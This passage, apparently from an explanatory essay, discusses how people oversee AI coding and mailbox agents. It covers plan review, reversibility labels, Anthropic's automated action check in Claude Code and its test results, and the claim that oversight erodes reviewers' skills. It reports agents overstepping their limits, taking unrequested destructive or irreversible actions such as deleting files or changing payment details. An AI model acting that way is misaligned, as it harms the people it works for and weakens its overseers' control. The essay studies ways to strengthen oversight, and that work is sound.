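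Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission prompts. This is the main evidence for reviewing plans, but it doesn't prove that users find the errors. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, point out that people may accept a plan uncritically because it looks coherent. They gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider how changing a key step would affect the result, some did both, and some did neither.

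Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding to mental load. Asking about both assumptions and changing a step was no better and may have been worse. Participants nevertheless thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, so a company that chose between the two prompts by asking its users would have picked the less effective one. For the mailbox agent, a useful prompt might be "Which of these messages does the plan assume you no longer need?"

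People can also become careless about the work that follows once they have approved a plan. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a programmer who has explored a design and then delegated it may rush the final review because the plan feels familiar. The manager could approve "delete obsolete contracts" in good faith and then approve the list of files without checking it carefully, even though the mistake is in the list.

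There is even less evidence for reserving approval for risky actions. This approach makes sense if reviewers tire, and Anthropic's testers did catch less after many prompts. Practitioners also report reading requests more carefully when they involve writing or deleting something. But in Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant, people who decided on every action blocked slightly more overreach than those who saw only the ten actions a model referred to them. Eighteen requests may have been too few to tire anyone, so the benefit might appear only over a longer period. Still, the result shows that a shorter list doesn't by itself make people stricter.

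### When the label is wrong

Sorting actions by reversibility creates a new kind of mistake, in which an action is classed as reversible but its consequences aren't. Suppose the agent changes a supplier's bank details in the company's records. Editing a record is normally easy to reverse, so the software allows the change and adds it to a summary for Friday. On Thursday evening, the accounts system pays every outstanding invoice using the new details. Restoring the old details on Friday takes one click, but it doesn't recover the money already sent.

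The wrong label removed the approval that might have stopped the change, and it gave the manager reason to think she could safely look later. The edit was reversible for a day or two, so a good label would have included the time of the next payment run as a deadline.

How much mislabelling the arrangement can tolerate depends on how many more harmful actions the manager catches when she has fewer to review. Suppose she catches three in ten harmful irreversible actions when she has to approve everything, and nine in ten when she sees only the actions labelled irreversible. If a third of the harmful ones are mislabelled, she still catches six in ten overall, double the original rate. The arrangement does worse than approving everything only if more than two-thirds are mislabelled. But if the shorter list raises her catch rate only to four in ten, mislabelling a quarter of the harmful actions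 would cancel the benefit.

No published study seems to have measured how often this happens in real use. A person who reviewed a sample of Waghmare and Sufi's tool registry rated nearly half of the tools as harder to reverse than the registry indicated, so the problem may be common. Wrongly labelling an action as irreversible causes one unnecessary request, while wrongly labelling it as reversible can cost the full £10,000. Software should therefore treat an action as irreversible when there is no good evidence either way, as Waghmare and Sufi's classifier does with unknown tools.

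### The change of default in August 2026

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It left the check optional for large organisations at first, so their administrators could review the change. On 22 October it announced that the check would become the default the following week in most of its Claude apps on the same plans.

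The check examines each action before it runs and aims to block any that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. After a block, the agent usually tries a safer route or asks the user. If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the software returns to manual approval. People are still involved but no longer approve each step. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

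The strongest evidence is the tester experiment, in which the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. At that rate, the manager's expected loss would be £5.50 a batch, compared with £43 at the testers' rate.

The detailed results also show that the testers would have added little as a second line of defence. The check let through 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Using both would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

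Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of those with the automated check, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users chose which mode to work in, so the two sets of sessions may have differed in other ways. Anthropic also reports that users in organisations complete about 25% more code changes with the check, but the keenest users may have adopted it first. Anthropic sells the product and produced most of this evidence itself, although outside firms carried out some of the security testing.

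### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues, also writing in August 2026, attribute the problem to how companies design and use agents. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who rely on an agent do less of the underlying work and lose the knowledge and critical judgement they need to check the agent's work. As the agent does more, these people have more to review and are less prepared to review it.

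They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident, simplified summaries that are easy to skim, which would make later reviewers less careful.

Their proposals include the friction and planted errors discussed above, along with breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks. They want overseers to do the underlying work regularly without AI, and to learn what kinds of error to expect and how to notice when their own attention is slipping. They would also assign oversight of an agent to people who don't benefit when its work is approved, and remove productivity targets that discourage careful review.

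The evidence for these claims varies. Mitchell and colleagues draw on decades of research into automation, including Bainbridge's argument that manual skill fades without use. For AI agents, they rely more on early studies and people's own accounts of losing focus. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that is weak evidence that a programmer will miss a dangerous command. The training loop is a reasonable worry, but they don't show that it has happened.

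One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. One reply is that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as it works through a plan. This difference is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation. Experienced users of Claude Code supervise differently from beginners, though nobody has shown that they catch more harmful actions.

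The tester experiment supports both Anthropic's claim that people are poor at approving individual commands and the complaint that permission prompts are a bad way to involve them. It compared the automated check with ordinary prompts, so it can't show how well people would do with shorter sessions, planted errors and training. The forcing functions in the meal experiment raised the share of errors people corrected from 8% to 27%, but a similar gain would still leave the testers far below 89%.

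The two positions also overlap. Mitchell and colleagues include automated checks among their proposals, and Anthropic wants people to review the most serious changes. The main difficulty is keeping those people able to do it. Someone who has let an agent run a company's servers for a year may no longer know them well enough to see what is wrong with a proposed change. Keeping the old permission prompts would have done little to prevent this, because approving routine commands is poor practice for judging a difficult one.

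Working without the agent is a more promising way to practice. If the manager sorted her own mail one day in every 20, she would give up about 5% of the time the agent saves her, and she would keep some sense of which suppliers and contracts matter. An employer could test whether this is worth the time by giving half its managers such days for six months, then planting the same errors in all the managers' high-stakes reviews.
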